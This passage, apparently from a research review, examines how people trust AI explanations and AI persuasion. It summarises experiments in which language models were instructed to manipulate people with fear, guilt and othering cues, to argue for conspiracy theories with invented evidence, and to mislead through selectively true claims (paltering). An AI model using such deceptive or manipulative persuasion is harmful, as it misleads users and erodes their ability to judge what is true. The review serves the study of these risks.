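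Wrong answers planted by researchers may differ from a model's own mistakes. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) used real predictions by GPT-4o. The model was right about two-thirds of the time on whether a school student would pass a class, and about three-quarters of the time on whether a person earned more than a certain income. They randomly assigned 320 people to see the prediction alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. After some practice, each person made 20 decisions and learned the right answer after each one.

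People followed the AI significantly more often when its prediction came with a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. Persuasive explanations had a similar effect, but it fell just short of statistical significance. The increase was smaller with extreme explanations, which used the language of propaganda. Accuracy didn't change significantly in any condition.

More reliance with no measured gain in accuracy does not establish that people became worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Suppose the AI is right 70 per cent of the time and people follow it 5 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. They gain 3.5 points of accuracy on its right predictions and lose 1.5 on its wrong ones, so accuracy should rise by 2 points. For accuracy to stay level, reliance on wrong predictions would have to rise more than twice as much as reliance on right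 ones, which would mean poorer discrimination. But with about 1,600 decisions in each condition, the difference in accuracy could vary by about 3 points either way by chance, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain of 2.

Marusich and colleagues looked at right and wrong predictions separately. People who saw only the prediction followed right predictions noticeably more often than wrong ones. With explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose by as much as reliance on right ones, and in some cases by more. The researchers present this as an exploratory finding and show it only in a chart, without a statistical test. Of the 80 people who saw only the prediction, 24 were more accurate than the AI, compared with 25 people given neutral explanations and 18 and 19 in the two persuasive conditions, but chance could account for that difference.

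The explanations plausibly made people worse at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones. A table of facts about a student lets people judge the prediction for themselves, while an explanation emphasizes the facts that support the prediction and explains away the rest. According to one explanation, a woman's 28-hour working week might simply reflect a highly paid, flexible job. That gives readers a reason to ignore her short hours, which some would otherwise have taken as grounds to doubt the AI.

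### Detail and confidence

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, separately varied detail and confidence, two features that often occur together in an expert's answer. Their 304 participants each judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after reading an AI's reply. Some replies were brief, with one fact and one citation, while others had at least two facts, two citations and two statistics. The tone was hedged ("might"), neutral or emphatic ("undoubtedly").

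Detailed replies moved beliefs towards the AI's position by an estimated 3.7 points more than brief ones. Neutral replies moved beliefs by 15.6 points on average, emphatic ones by 13.2 and hedged ones by 10.6. People had more than double the odds of changing sides when replies were detailed rather than brief, and when they were neutral rather than hedged. An emphatic tone had no reliable effect on whether people changed sides, although people thought emphatic and neutral replies had influenced them about equally.

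Some of the apparent resistance to the AI came from misunderstanding. In about one trial in ten, participants misidentified the AI's position. Their beliefs moved away from the AI's actual position in 19.3 per cent of trials, but away from the position they thought it held in only 12.2 per cent. Researchers who don't check whether participants understood the advice could mistake confusion for scepticism.

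In the study by Wu and colleagues, the AI was always right on factual claims, so agreeing with it was the same as being accurate, and both rose from 63.3 to 80.0 per cent. The study therefore can't show whether detail helps people recognise a right answer or makes any answer more convincing. It also excluded ten people who got fewer than half the factual questions right, and these were the people who agreed with the AI least. Steyvers and colleagues did include wrong answers, and found that longer explanations raised people's confidence without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. That makes it more likely that detail would make false claims more convincing too, although length and detail are not quite the same.

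### Where the four studies agree

Explanations make people more willing to accept an AI's answer, including a wrong one. Danry and colleagues and Marusich and colleagues both found this by comparing answers with and without explanations. Their tasks were very different, and one study used planted errors while the other used errors a model had made. This is the best supported of the shared findings.

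The studies offer less direct evidence about discrimination, meaning people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. None found that fuller or more persuasive explanations improved it, but only Fan and colleagues and Marusich and colleagues reported results that bear directly on the question. Fan's near-zero gap applies to ratings that people attributed to the explanation, and Marusich's finding needs a confirmatory test. People did discriminate better when they knew something about the subject or the question was easy. An invalid argument may also have made some readers more skeptical, though the evidence for this comes from a handful of headlines.

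In the three studies that varied the manner of explanation, a sober explanation did at least as well as one that pushed harder. Flattery and sympathy earned less trust than a neutral tone, adding propaganda to a plain explanation made it no more effective, and statements with "undoubtedly" changed fewer minds than simple ones. Teaching people to distrust an AI that sounds pushy would therefore leave them exposed to sober explanations, which are the more persuasive kind. Wu and colleagues' model left out words like "might" and "possibly" by default, so they didn't have to instruct it to write in a neutral tone.

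## Persuasion experiments broken down by strategy and accuracy

Many arguments that people have with an AI concern opinions, such as whether taxes should be higher. Opinions like these can't be marked right or wrong, so researchers who study political persuasion usually can't calculate a truth advantage. They can still vary how the AI argues and check whether the facts it cites are true. Hackenburg and colleagues did both in what they believed was the largest study of AI persuasion at the time.

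Three experiments with adults in the United Kingdom ran between December 2024 and May 2025. They involved 42,357 people, some of whom are counted more than once in the sample of 76,977. Participants rated a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The 707 positions were balanced between left and right.

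### Eight instructions for arguing about politics

At the start of each conversation, the researchers gave the model one of eight instructions at random. The most basic told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Six others told it to:

- offer plenty of facts and evidence
- tell stories
- appeal to the listener's moral values
- draw out the listener's views before arguing (known as deep canvassing)
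- show that other people agree
- use the techniques of parliamentary debate

The eighth described all of these strategies and let the model choose.

Compared with the control group, the basic instruction moved opinions by 8.34 points and the instruction to use facts moved them by 10.60. The next best strategy was 1.37 points more persuasive than the basic instruction. Deep canvassing and appeals to moral values did worse than giving the model no strategy. Both could still be effective when humans use them. The researchers point out that people may think an AI has less empathy, which would hurt a strategy that depends on listening.

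Adding personal information about the listener, such as age and political party, increased persuasion by less than half a point on average. This gain is small given how much the technique has worried the public.

Hackenburg and colleagues think that facts worked best because the models could supply so many of them. Across the eight instructions, those that produced more checkable claims also persuaded people more, by about 0.30 points per extra claim. The correlation was 0.77, but with so few instructions to compare, the true value could be between 0.09 and 0.99. They estimate that the number of claims explains 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions tested.

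The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. In one test, the researchers generated several replies and sent only the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. With open-weight models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would explain about 0.35 points of the gain. The replies must have improved in some other way too, perhaps by using better claims or stating them more clearly.

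Participants said they had learned more from the more persuasive kinds of conversation, though a long list of figures could have given them that impression without teaching them much.

### Persuasion and accuracy

The researchers used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of all 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81 per cent did. The instruction to use facts persuaded people most, but it also made the most persuasive models less accurate. With that instruction, 62 per cent of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 56 and 70 per cent in the second experiment, and 72 and 82 per cent in the third.

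The table shows what happened to persuasion and accuracy when the researchers changed the model or its training. The last row comes from a test in which they told a model to make things up.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Sending the reply predicted to persuade most (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
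| Training on about 9,000 successful conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Telling Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

The first two changes made models more persuasive and less accurate. But when the researchers trained open models of different sizes in the same way, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Persuasiveness rose by 1.8 points for every tenfold increase in the computing used to build them. A model can therefore become more persuasive without becoming less truthful, and the risk seems to come from selecting or instructing models for persuasion.

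To estimate how persuasive an AI could be with every advantage combined, Hackenburg and colleagues predicted the effect of each combination of model, instruction, training and personal information. They then measured how far opinions had actually moved in the 500 conversations with the highest predicted effects. They made each prediction from data that excluded that conversation, which reduces the risk of selecting conversations where opinions moved by chance.

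| | Most persuasive setup | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion (points) | 15.9 | 9.4 |
| Shift among people who disagreed at first (points) | 26.1 | 15.2 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 22.5 | 5.6 |
| Share of claims rated inaccurate | 30.0% | 16.0% |

In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues gave slightly different figures of 22.1 claims, with 29.7 per cent inaccurate.

Multiplying the last two rows gives a rough estimate of how many accurate and inaccurate claims people heard. In the most persuasive setup, a conversation contained about seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation. But it also contained about 16 accurate claims, compared with fewer than five. People who heard three times as many accurate claims had more reason to change their minds, so at least part of the extra persuasion may have been justified.

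The accuracy ratings have their own limits. Two professional fact-checkers rated 198 messages, and their scores correlated well with the automatic ones (0.84). But those messages all came from the older version of GPT-4o, which made far fewer claims than the newer one when told to use facts. A model that produces 25 facts in nine minutes will probably include obscure ones, and if the automatic checker gave low scores to true claims that it couldn't confirm, the fall in accuracy would look larger than it was. Accuracy also varied between experiments. With the same instruction, GPT-4.5 scored 56 per cent in one and 72 per cent in the next, a bigger difference than the instruction made in either.

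### Whether the false claims did the persuading

The most persuasive models may have made false claims because a model that makes more claims gets more of them wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues favour this explanation over the alternative, that false claims themselves persuade, for two reasons. First, telling Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, to use fabricated information did not make it significantly more persuasive than telling it to use facts. Second, across all their conditions, a higher number of inaccurate claims was not associated with more persuasion after they adjusted for the total number of claims.

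The first test was weaker than it sounds, because the model barely followed the instruction. The share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. If the model made ten claims per conversation, that would be one extra false claim in every four conversations. Even if a false claim were twice as persuasive as a true one, at 0.60 points rather than 0.30, the average effect would have risen by less than 0.1 points. The experiment could not have detected an increase that small, because its margin of error was about 1 point either way.

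The second test covers a much wider range of accuracy, but the researchers did not assign accuracy at random. Models that made more false claims also differed in size, training and style.

For trust calibration, it matters more whether false claims persuade people less than true ones. The most persuasive setup got about 30 per cent of its claims wrong, so any persuasiveness it lost because listeners noticed and discounted false claims was smaller than what it gained in other ways. People may still have discounted them. The fabricating model was 0.7 points less persuasive, as we would expect if they did, but chance could easily explain a difference of that size.

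### Taking the facts away

If facts are what persuade people, an AI that isn't allowed to use them should be much less persuasive. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested this with people who believed a conspiracy theory. In the first of two experiments, 1,290 Americans each described a theory they found convincing and explained why. A language model summarized the description in a single statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). GPT-4 then tried to talk the participant out of the belief, and the participant rated the statement again.

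The researchers started with a standard conversation and changed one thing at a time. Two of the changes affected only how they measured belief and made no clear difference. The table shows the others.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
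| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told not to use facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly less effective than the standard one. The other changes may also have had an effect, but with about 130 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half the standard effect. The warning, for example, might have reduced persuasion by a quarter without the researchers being able to tell.

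The result for facts is more convincing, although the instruction changed several things at once. It barred the AI from using evidence, counterarguments and reasoning, so the AI had to say that the theory was false without showing why. The AI made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions, and hardly ever cited a source. It also used many more analogies, stories and appeals to feeling. In 91 per cent of its opening messages, it acknowledged the emotions behind the belief and asked the participant to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. Some participants may have found this irritating, which may have contributed to the poor result along with the missing facts.

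Even the 3.8 points may overstate the AI's effect without facts, because belief also fell by 1.4 points among people in the second experiment (903 participants) who only chatted with the AI about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs.

### Quantity and relevance

In both studies, factual arguments persuaded people best, but the results differ on how much the number of claims matters. When Costello and colleagues told the AI to be brief, it wrote about half as many words and made 17.7 claims per conversation instead of 26.2. If each claim were worth 0.30 points, as in the political conversations, the brief version should have been about 2.6 points less effective. After adjusting for people's initial belief, it was 2.7 points more effective, and the 95 per cent interval ran from 1.5 points less effective to 6.9 more, which excludes the 2.6-point loss predicted from the political study.

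One possible reason is that the first few claims have most of the effect. An average political conversation contained 5.6 claims, so adding more could still help, whereas even the short conversations about conspiracy theories contained about 18. Relevance may also explain the difference. The participants had told the AI why they believed the theory, and a single fact that answered someone's main reason could persuade them more than ten that didn't. Costello and colleagues suggest that the right evidence may matter more than the amount, but they didn't vary the two separately.

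There is more agreement across the studies that a single message can have most of the effect of a full conversation. In the second conspiracy experiment, which used GPT-5.2, one message tailored to the person's belief had an estimated 79 per cent of the effect. In the political experiments, a 200-word message had about two-thirds of the effect. Wearing people down over several replies therefore can't be essential to persuasion.

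Costello and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the AI's opening messages on 16 strategies, which they combined into five groups. Among conversations with the same instructions, belief fell further when the AI relied more on facts and evidence, and when it cited more sources and experts. Building rapport, telling stories and pointing out the harms of conspiracy theories made no clear difference. But the AI chose these strategies itself, so the pattern may partly reflect which theories were easiest to refute.

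### What people said persuaded them

After the first experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to explain their reactions in a sentence or two. People whose belief had fallen overwhelmingly mentioned facts, evidence and logic that addressed their own claims. Far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. People whose belief had not fallen complained that the evidence was thin or that the AI was biased.

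These answers fit the experimental results but are weak evidence on their own. The analysis left out the group that heard no facts, so nearly everyone included had heard many. The researchers also asked persuaded participants what they had found persuasive about the AI's comments, which invited them to name something in the argument. People impressed by a fluent, confident tone might not have realized it, and probably would not have wanted to say so if they had.

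Participants who trusted AI more were also persuaded more, though people seldom mentioned trust. They rated their trust in new AI technologies from 1 to 7 before the conversation. In pooled data from the second experiment and two earlier ones (2,594 people), each extra point of trust went with a 2.1-point larger persuasive effect. The AI still persuaded people whose trust was one standard deviation below average, with an effect of 10.7 points. Because people gave their ratings before reading the argument, the ratings couldn't reflect how good it was. The results therefore don't show whether the trust was well placed.

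Some people were persuaded without accepting everything the AI said. Among people whose belief fell by 20 points or less, 22 per cent included a criticism in their answer, compared with 6 per cent of those whose belief fell further.

### Manipulation on request

Making factual claims is a legitimate way to change someone's mind, even if some of the claims turn out to be wrong. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied less legitimate methods. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary investment between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements.

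The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. For the first, they gave the AI a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and told it to use manipulative cues. For the second, they gave the AI a hidden goal but didn't tell it to manipulate, and they told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. The third group read cards that favoured one side and had no contact with the AI.

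The researchers used another language model to check the policy conversations for manipulative cues. It flagged at least one in 30.3 per cent of replies when the researchers had asked for manipulation and in 8.8 per cent when they hadn't. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and "othering and maligning", which means turning the listener against other people.

Participants' experiences in the two groups may have differed less than these percentages suggest, because each conversation had at least five replies. If cues occurred independently, about 84 per cent of people in the first group and 37 per cent in the second would have encountered at least one within five replies. Cues probably cluster in some conversations, which would lower both figures, but many people in the "unmanipulated" group must still have encountered one.

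Akbulut and colleagues measured four outcomes: whether people strengthened a belief they already leaned towards, whether they switched sides, whether they made a commitment in principle (such as agreeing to sign a petition), and whether they gave up some of their bonus money. On policy, the AI did better than the cards on three of the four outcomes, but asking it to manipulate made no significant difference to any of the four. Manipulation had a clear advantage on one outcome in each of the other two tasks, strengthening more beliefs about investments and making more people switch sides in the supplement task.

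The lack of a significant difference does not rule out a moderate one. If the researchers divided people about equally between tasks and groups, and half of each group started out opposed to the AI's position, each comparison of how many people switched sides involved about 560 people per group. A comparison of that size would often miss a true difference of less than about 8 percentage points. This study could easily have missed a manipulative AI changing the minds of five more people in every hundred, which would be a worrying effect.

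The comparison with cards also makes the results harder to interpret. On supplements, people who talked to the AI that had not been instructed to manipulate were less likely to strengthen their belief than people who read the cards. This difference may be due more to the cards than to the AI, since the researchers had presented the cards as reviews from a focus group, which people may have found unusually convincing.

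On policies and supplements, participants in India were more likely than participants in the other countries to make commitments, but less likely to strengthen their beliefs. The researchers pooled the three groups for this comparison, so the difference may reflect how willing people in each country are to sign or pay for things in general rather than how they responded to the AI.

### Which cues went with changed beliefs

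Akbulut and colleagues then looked at individual cues. Conversations that appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's beliefs, while those that maligned others or made people doubt their surroundings, such as information and institutions, were more likely to. If these patterns were causal, they would show people resisting some kinds of manipulation and giving in to others. People may recognise attempts to frighten them more easily than attempts to make them suspicious of somebody else.

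There are several reasons to be cautious about these correlations. The researchers didn't correct for the number they tested, and all of them came from the policy task. The researchers also revised the results after finding a data-filtering error in an earlier version of the paper. And because the AI chose its own cues, it might have used fear or guilt mainly with people who were already resisting it.

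The researchers randomly assigned only a general instruction to manipulate, not the individual cues. That instruction seems to have made little difference on policy. We might expect this result if some cues helped and others hurt, but also if none of them mattered much.

### What the averages would have shown

An overall average would have hidden all the main findings about strategy. The clearest case is the conspiracy experiment, where belief fell by an average of about 10.7 points across all eight versions. This is almost the same as the 10.9 points for the standard conversation, even though one version was only about a third as effective. Someone who saw only the average could reasonably conclude that none of the researchers' changes mattered.

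In the political experiments, factual claims worked better than moral appeals, but accuracy fell when models made more factual claims. The average shift of 9.4 points shows neither result, and finding the drop in accuracy required a separate check of every claim. In the manipulation study, some cues went with more belief change and others with less, and a single comparison between the AI and the cards would have combined them.

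Breaking persuasion down by strategy does not measure trust calibration, and none of the three designs properly compares sound arguments with unsound ones of the same kind. Hackenburg and colleagues came closest when they told a model to fabricate information, but the model added too few false claims to show whether people noticed the difference.

The researchers invented the funds and supplements in the manipulation study, so people's choices can't be checked against right answers. The study does test a related ability, giving less weight to an AI that argues unfairly. People showed no clear sign of doing this on policy. However, the manipulative AI also used ordinary arguments, and people who ignored its threats and listened to its reasons would have been judging it quite well.

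In the conspiracy experiments, the AI always argued against the theory. Most of the theories were presumably false, so a fall in belief usually made people's views more accurate. Costello and colleagues sorted the AI's claims by type, not accuracy, and had no group in which the AI used false claims to support its case. Their results are good evidence that people who believe conspiracy theories respond to evidence, but the experiments didn't test whether the same people would have resisted evidence the AI had made up.

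## Doubting the details and accepting the overall account

A reader can doubt most of an AI's claims and still be persuaded of its conclusion, as the teacher would be if she doubted the censuses but accepted the figure of 200,000 plague deaths. In such cases, the reader's trust in individual claims is low, but her belief in the conclusion rises a lot. This can be reasonable, because many weak reasons can together make a strong case.

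### When small doubts and a large shift fit together

Suppose a reader gives a conspiracy theory a 20 per cent chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4. An AI makes ten claims in its favour, and she lets each one count only slightly. She thinks she is 1.3 times as likely to hear such a claim if the theory is true as if it is false. This number is the likelihood ratio, and each claim multiplies her odds by it:

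final odds = 0.25 × 1.3¹⁰ ≈ 3.4

Odds of 3.4 to 1 equal a probability of about 78 per cent. The first claim alone raises her probability only from 20 to 25 per cent.

A ratio of 1.3 fits someone who disbelieves most of what she hears. Suppose she thinks that, if the theory is false, any given claim has a 30 per cent chance of being based on a real fact and a 70 per cent chance of being made up by the AI. A real fact would double the odds of the theory and an invented one would not change them, so each claim multiplies the odds by 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3. After ten claims she is 78 per cent sure of the theory but thinks each claim has only about a 43 per cent chance of being real. These beliefs are consistent because she is almost certain that some of the ten claims are real and doesn't need to know which.

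This works only if the claims are independent evidence. If all ten come from one report, they count as one piece of evidence, and her belief should stop at 25 per cent. If the theory needs every claim to be true, each doubtful claim makes it less likely instead of more. A conclusion that depends on three independent steps, each with an even chance of being right, has a 12.5 per cent chance of being right.

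How the AI chose its claims also matters. If it would have found ten equally good claims for either side, she was just as likely to hear a case like this whether the theory was true or false. The likelihood ratio for the whole set is then 1, so her belief should stay at 20 per cent, even if all ten claims are true. If the AI could always make such a case for a true theory but only half the time for a false one, the ratio is 2 and her belief should rise to 33 per cent. Checking the claims one by one won't tell her which situation she is in.

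### Why people might keep an account after it loses its support

Psychologists have long studied what happens when someone takes back part of a story. In the usual task, described in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, people read 10 to 15 statements about an unfolding event. An early statement suggests a cause and a later one corrects it. Johnson and Seifert used a story about a fictitious warehouse fire, first blamed on carelessly stored flammable materials. According to *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect*, participants acknowledged the retraction but still relied on the original explanation when they answered questions about the fire.

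This continued influence appears even in people who remember the correction, and even after a warning that misinformation tends to persist. Corrections help, but *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* notes that they often fail to reduce a false claim's influence to the level seen in people who never read it.

There are two main explanations, and both could be true. The retrieval-failure account holds that people store both the claim and its correction in memory, but the claim comes to mind automatically while the correction takes effort to recall. The model-updating account holds that people build a mental model of the event in which the false claim is the cause. Removing the claim leaves the event unexplained, and people may prefer a faulty explanation to none. Corrections that supply another cause do work better, though they often don't eliminate the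 effect.

*The continued influence effect and situation models* (Schaper and Bayen, 2026) tests the two accounts against each other. Its 435 participants read a fictitious report in which one source blamed a company's toxic waste for the shutdown of a waterworks and another withdrew the accusation. Each source was either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger. Some participants learned how credible a source was before they read its statement, and others only afterwards. If people build credibility into their model of the event, it should matter only when they learn it before reading the statement. If the problem lies in recall, learning it afterwards could still help them decide what to believe.

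Credibility affected judgements only when participants knew it in advance. During the study, the researchers also asked questions to gauge how participants understood the event. The answers accounted for all of the effect of the first source's credibility and part of the effect of the second's.

This supports model updating, but the evidence has two weaknesses. The questions about the event and the final test both measured agreement with the original accusation, so we would expect them to be related anyway. And if the groups were equal in size, the comparison among participants who learned of credibility late had about 109 people on each side, so it could have missed an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. If the result holds, it suggests that a label on AI-written text should come before the text.

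A false claim may keep influencing people after it is retracted only if it fits the rest of the account. *Did he or didn't he?* offers this as one explanation for the mixed results of studies on whether retracted accusations still affect people's impressions of a person. If the account is a list of unrelated facts about someone, retracting one leaves no gap. The parts of an AI's argument usually do fit together, because the model writes them to support one conclusion.

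Melanie Green and Timothy Brock proposed that readers absorbed in a story have less attention for its faults and adopt beliefs that fit it. Such readers should also trust the details while they are reading, so they would doubt the details but accept the overall account only if the doubts came later. In Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd's fuzzy-trace theory, people store the exact wording of what they read separately from its general meaning, and the wording fades faster. A week later, the teacher might remember that far more people died than the records show, but not that she had doubted the evidence.

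The table sets out what each explanation predicts if we apply it to AI arguments.

| Explanation | When the gap should be widest | What should narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up weak evidence | After many independent claims | Learning that the AI would have argued either side |
| Incomplete model updating | When the doubted claim fills a hole in the account | A better explanation to replace it |
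| Retrieval failure | When the reader is hurried or time has passed | A reminder of the doubt |
| Absorption in a story | After a vivid story, once doubts set in | A reason to read critically from the start |
| Memory for gist | Days later | Judging the conclusion while the details are fresh |

The retrieval-failure and gist-memory explanations both predict that the gap grows with time, but they differ on what the reader remembers. If retrieval fails, she recalls the claim but not her doubt about it. If she keeps only the gist, she recalls the conclusion but neither the claim nor the doubt.

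### An AI that argues for either side

In the conspiracy experiments of the previous section, the AI always argued against the theory. The same researchers, with a larger team, have since had it argue for conspiracies as well (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*). They asked people to name a theory they were unsure about and kept only those who rated it between 25 and 75 on the same 0-to-100 scale. They then randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued either for or against the theory. In three of the four experiments, the instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence.

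The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o without its safety training. Belief rose by 13.7 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, and the difference in size between these changes was well within chance. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o with 814 participants, and belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after the AI told her about "classified documents" and said that laboratories had found metals in the air.

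The average changes were about equal, but their distributions differed. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 8 per cent of those who heard the case for it. Arguments for a conspiracy more often produced small changes. Truth may therefore have some advantage in producing the largest changes of mind, although not all conspiracy theories are false, and the researchers treat them only as a stand-in for claims with little support.

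This is close to the case in which the reader should stay at 20 per cent. The AI was assigned a side at random and could argue persuasively for either. Its arguments did differ in accuracy. In the first experiment, an automatic fact-checker rated 26.5 per cent of the claims for conspiracies as probably false, compared with 11.8 per cent of the claims against them. A participant who could have checked the claims would have had some reason to favour the arguments against conspiracies, but the conversations typically lasted only about five minutes.

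Trust in generative AI also rose slightly more among people whose AI misled them by arguing for the conspiracy (0.51 points on a seven-point scale) than among those whose AI argued against it (0.37). They also rated their AI's arguments as stronger than the other group did (4.11 out of 5, against 3.84), more informative and less adversarial. Participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so an AI arguing against a theory had to challenge their judgement.

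The second experiment had similar results, but the paper is inconsistent about the other two. In a pooled analysis of all four experiments, limited to conversations in which the AI did as instructed, the AI that argued against conspiracies got better ratings. The paper's discussion section still has the opposite result, so it is safest to apply the finding only to the first two experiments.

These participants probably believed both the argument's claims and its conclusion, rather than doubting the details and accepting the overall account. The researchers did not ask about individual claims, but a rating of 4.11 out of 5 for the argument suggests that participants did not doubt its details.

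The fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, used four newer models with their normal safety settings. The table shows the three that mostly followed the instruction to argue for conspiracies.

| Model | Change when arguing for (points) | Change when arguing against (points) | Claims for the conspiracy rated false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
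| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

Gemini's claims were false more than twice as often as Claude's, and Gemini raised belief less. Readers would produce this pattern if they discounted false claims, but the three models also differ in style, length and skill, so it is very weak evidence that anyone noticed the false claims.

When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to argue for the conspiracy, the model argued against it in 62.5 per cent of conversations and declined in another 15.6 per cent. Only 3.6 per cent of its claims for conspiracies were false, and belief in the conspiracies fell by 14.0 points.

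Across all four experiments, people who trusted AI more at the start shifted their views further in whichever direction the AI argued, while frequent users of AI shifted theirs less. People with higher trust were therefore more likely to accept both kinds of argument, which reflects a difference in bias rather than in the ability to tell them apart.

### Taking the false claims back

Everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy then received a correction. They read that the AI might have used false information, then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o that had the full transcript and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief ended 5.8 points below its level before either conversation, and in the second, 3.2 points below.

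This counts strongly against the idea that a false account can't be dislodged once accepted. It also looks like the opposite of the continued influence effect, in which misinformation tends to keep some influence after it is corrected. The difference is probably due to how much the correction contained. A typical retraction is a sentence or two, whereas these participants learned that the AI had probably misled them and then heard detailed counter-evidence on a theory they had only half believed. This was in effect a second persuasive conversation in the other direction. On the model-updating account, it should work well because it can offer another explanation to replace the false one.

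The reversal therefore doesn't show that people discounted only the false claims. If they had, and the true claims had any force, belief should have ended a little above its starting point. It ended below that point, which suggests that the new arguments, or annoyance at the deception, helped lower it.

In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against their theory also received the correction. Their belief stayed down, so the correction did not simply undo whatever had come before. But in all four experiments, Costello and colleagues measured belief immediately afterwards. Both retrieval failure and gist memory predict that some of the conspiracy belief would return as the correction fades.

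An earlier result about measurement also suggests that belief in details and belief in conclusions can change together. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues usually had people rate a summary of their theory that included their reasons for believing it. Ratings might therefore have fallen because people gave up a particular reason while still holding the theory. To test this, the researchers had 164 participants rate a summary without the reasons. Belief fell by 13.3 points, compared with 10.9 for the standard summary. After adjusting for initial belief, the interval for the difference ran from a fall 1.6 points smaller without the reasons to one 6.1 points larger.

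People who lost their reasons for believing the theory apparently lost confidence in it too. But the study compared two groups, and participants did not rate the reasons separately from the theory. Some may have given up a reason and kept the theory, while others did the reverse.

Some people in that experiment criticised the AI even though their belief fell. They come closest to doubting the details while accepting the overall account, but people can complain that an AI is biased or repetitive without disbelieving its claims.

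### True claims that add up to a false conclusion

In the third experiment with arguments for both sides, the researchers told GPT-4o that it must use accurate and truthful arguments. Conditions for the 818 participants were otherwise the same as in the second experiment. With this instruction, GPT-4o argued against conspiracy theories as effectively as before, but argued for them much less effectively.

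It made GPT-4o less persuasive in two ways. In 14.8 per cent of the conversations in which GPT-4o was supposed to argue for the conspiracy, it didn't, and belief fell by 14.4 points. Often it began to lay out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In the rest, it argued for the conspiracy but raised belief by only about 7.6 points, 64 per cent of the rise in the second experiment. Together these figures imply an average rise of roughly 4 points, down from 12.

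The paper attributes the drop largely to the conversations in which the AI failed to argue its side, but by this calculation, weaker arguments contributed at least as much as those conversations did. This split is a rough estimate, because the AI may have abandoned the theories with the least evidence.

An effect of 7.6 points from mostly accurate claims is still worrying. In the quarter of conversations with the highest average accuracy, arguments for conspiracies raised belief by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three experiments. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. The AI can mention a suspicious coincidence and leave out its ordinary explanation, or put two true facts side by side so that one seems to have caused the other.

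This reverses the original problem, because the reader is right to trust the details. Her mistake is accepting the overall account, and neither doubting the individual claims nor checking them would prevent it. In the ten-claim example, all ten claims are true, but she wrongly treats them as a fair sample of the evidence.

The accuracy instruction is therefore only a partial safeguard, and anyone who wants to mislead people can leave it out. The researchers present the instruction as a proof of concept and did not preregister this experiment separately.

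### Private belief and public posts

People may believe a conclusion without being willing to repeat it. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to share it. The researchers counted anyone above 50 as willing to post, but did not ask anyone to publish anything.

After the AI argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. Arguments for the theory had much less effect on willingness to post, although they had moved belief about as far as the arguments against it. The share willing to post in favour rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, both just short of statistical significance. With Gemini, it rose by about 4 points, which could easily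 have been chance.

Perhaps participants who had come to believe the conspiracy were not confident enough to endorse it publicly. The researchers suggest that people take more care in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. Their caution could reflect remaining doubt that the belief scale missed, or it could reflect embarrassment, since someone may be fairly sure that a conspiracy is real and still not want colleagues to know. Even among people whose private belief had not moved towards the AI's position, arguments against conspiracies changed sharing more than arguments for them did.

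Belief and sharing were only moderately correlated, at 0.41 when the AI argued for the conspiracy and 0.34 when it argued against it, so measuring one gives a poor estimate of the other.

### How people resisted

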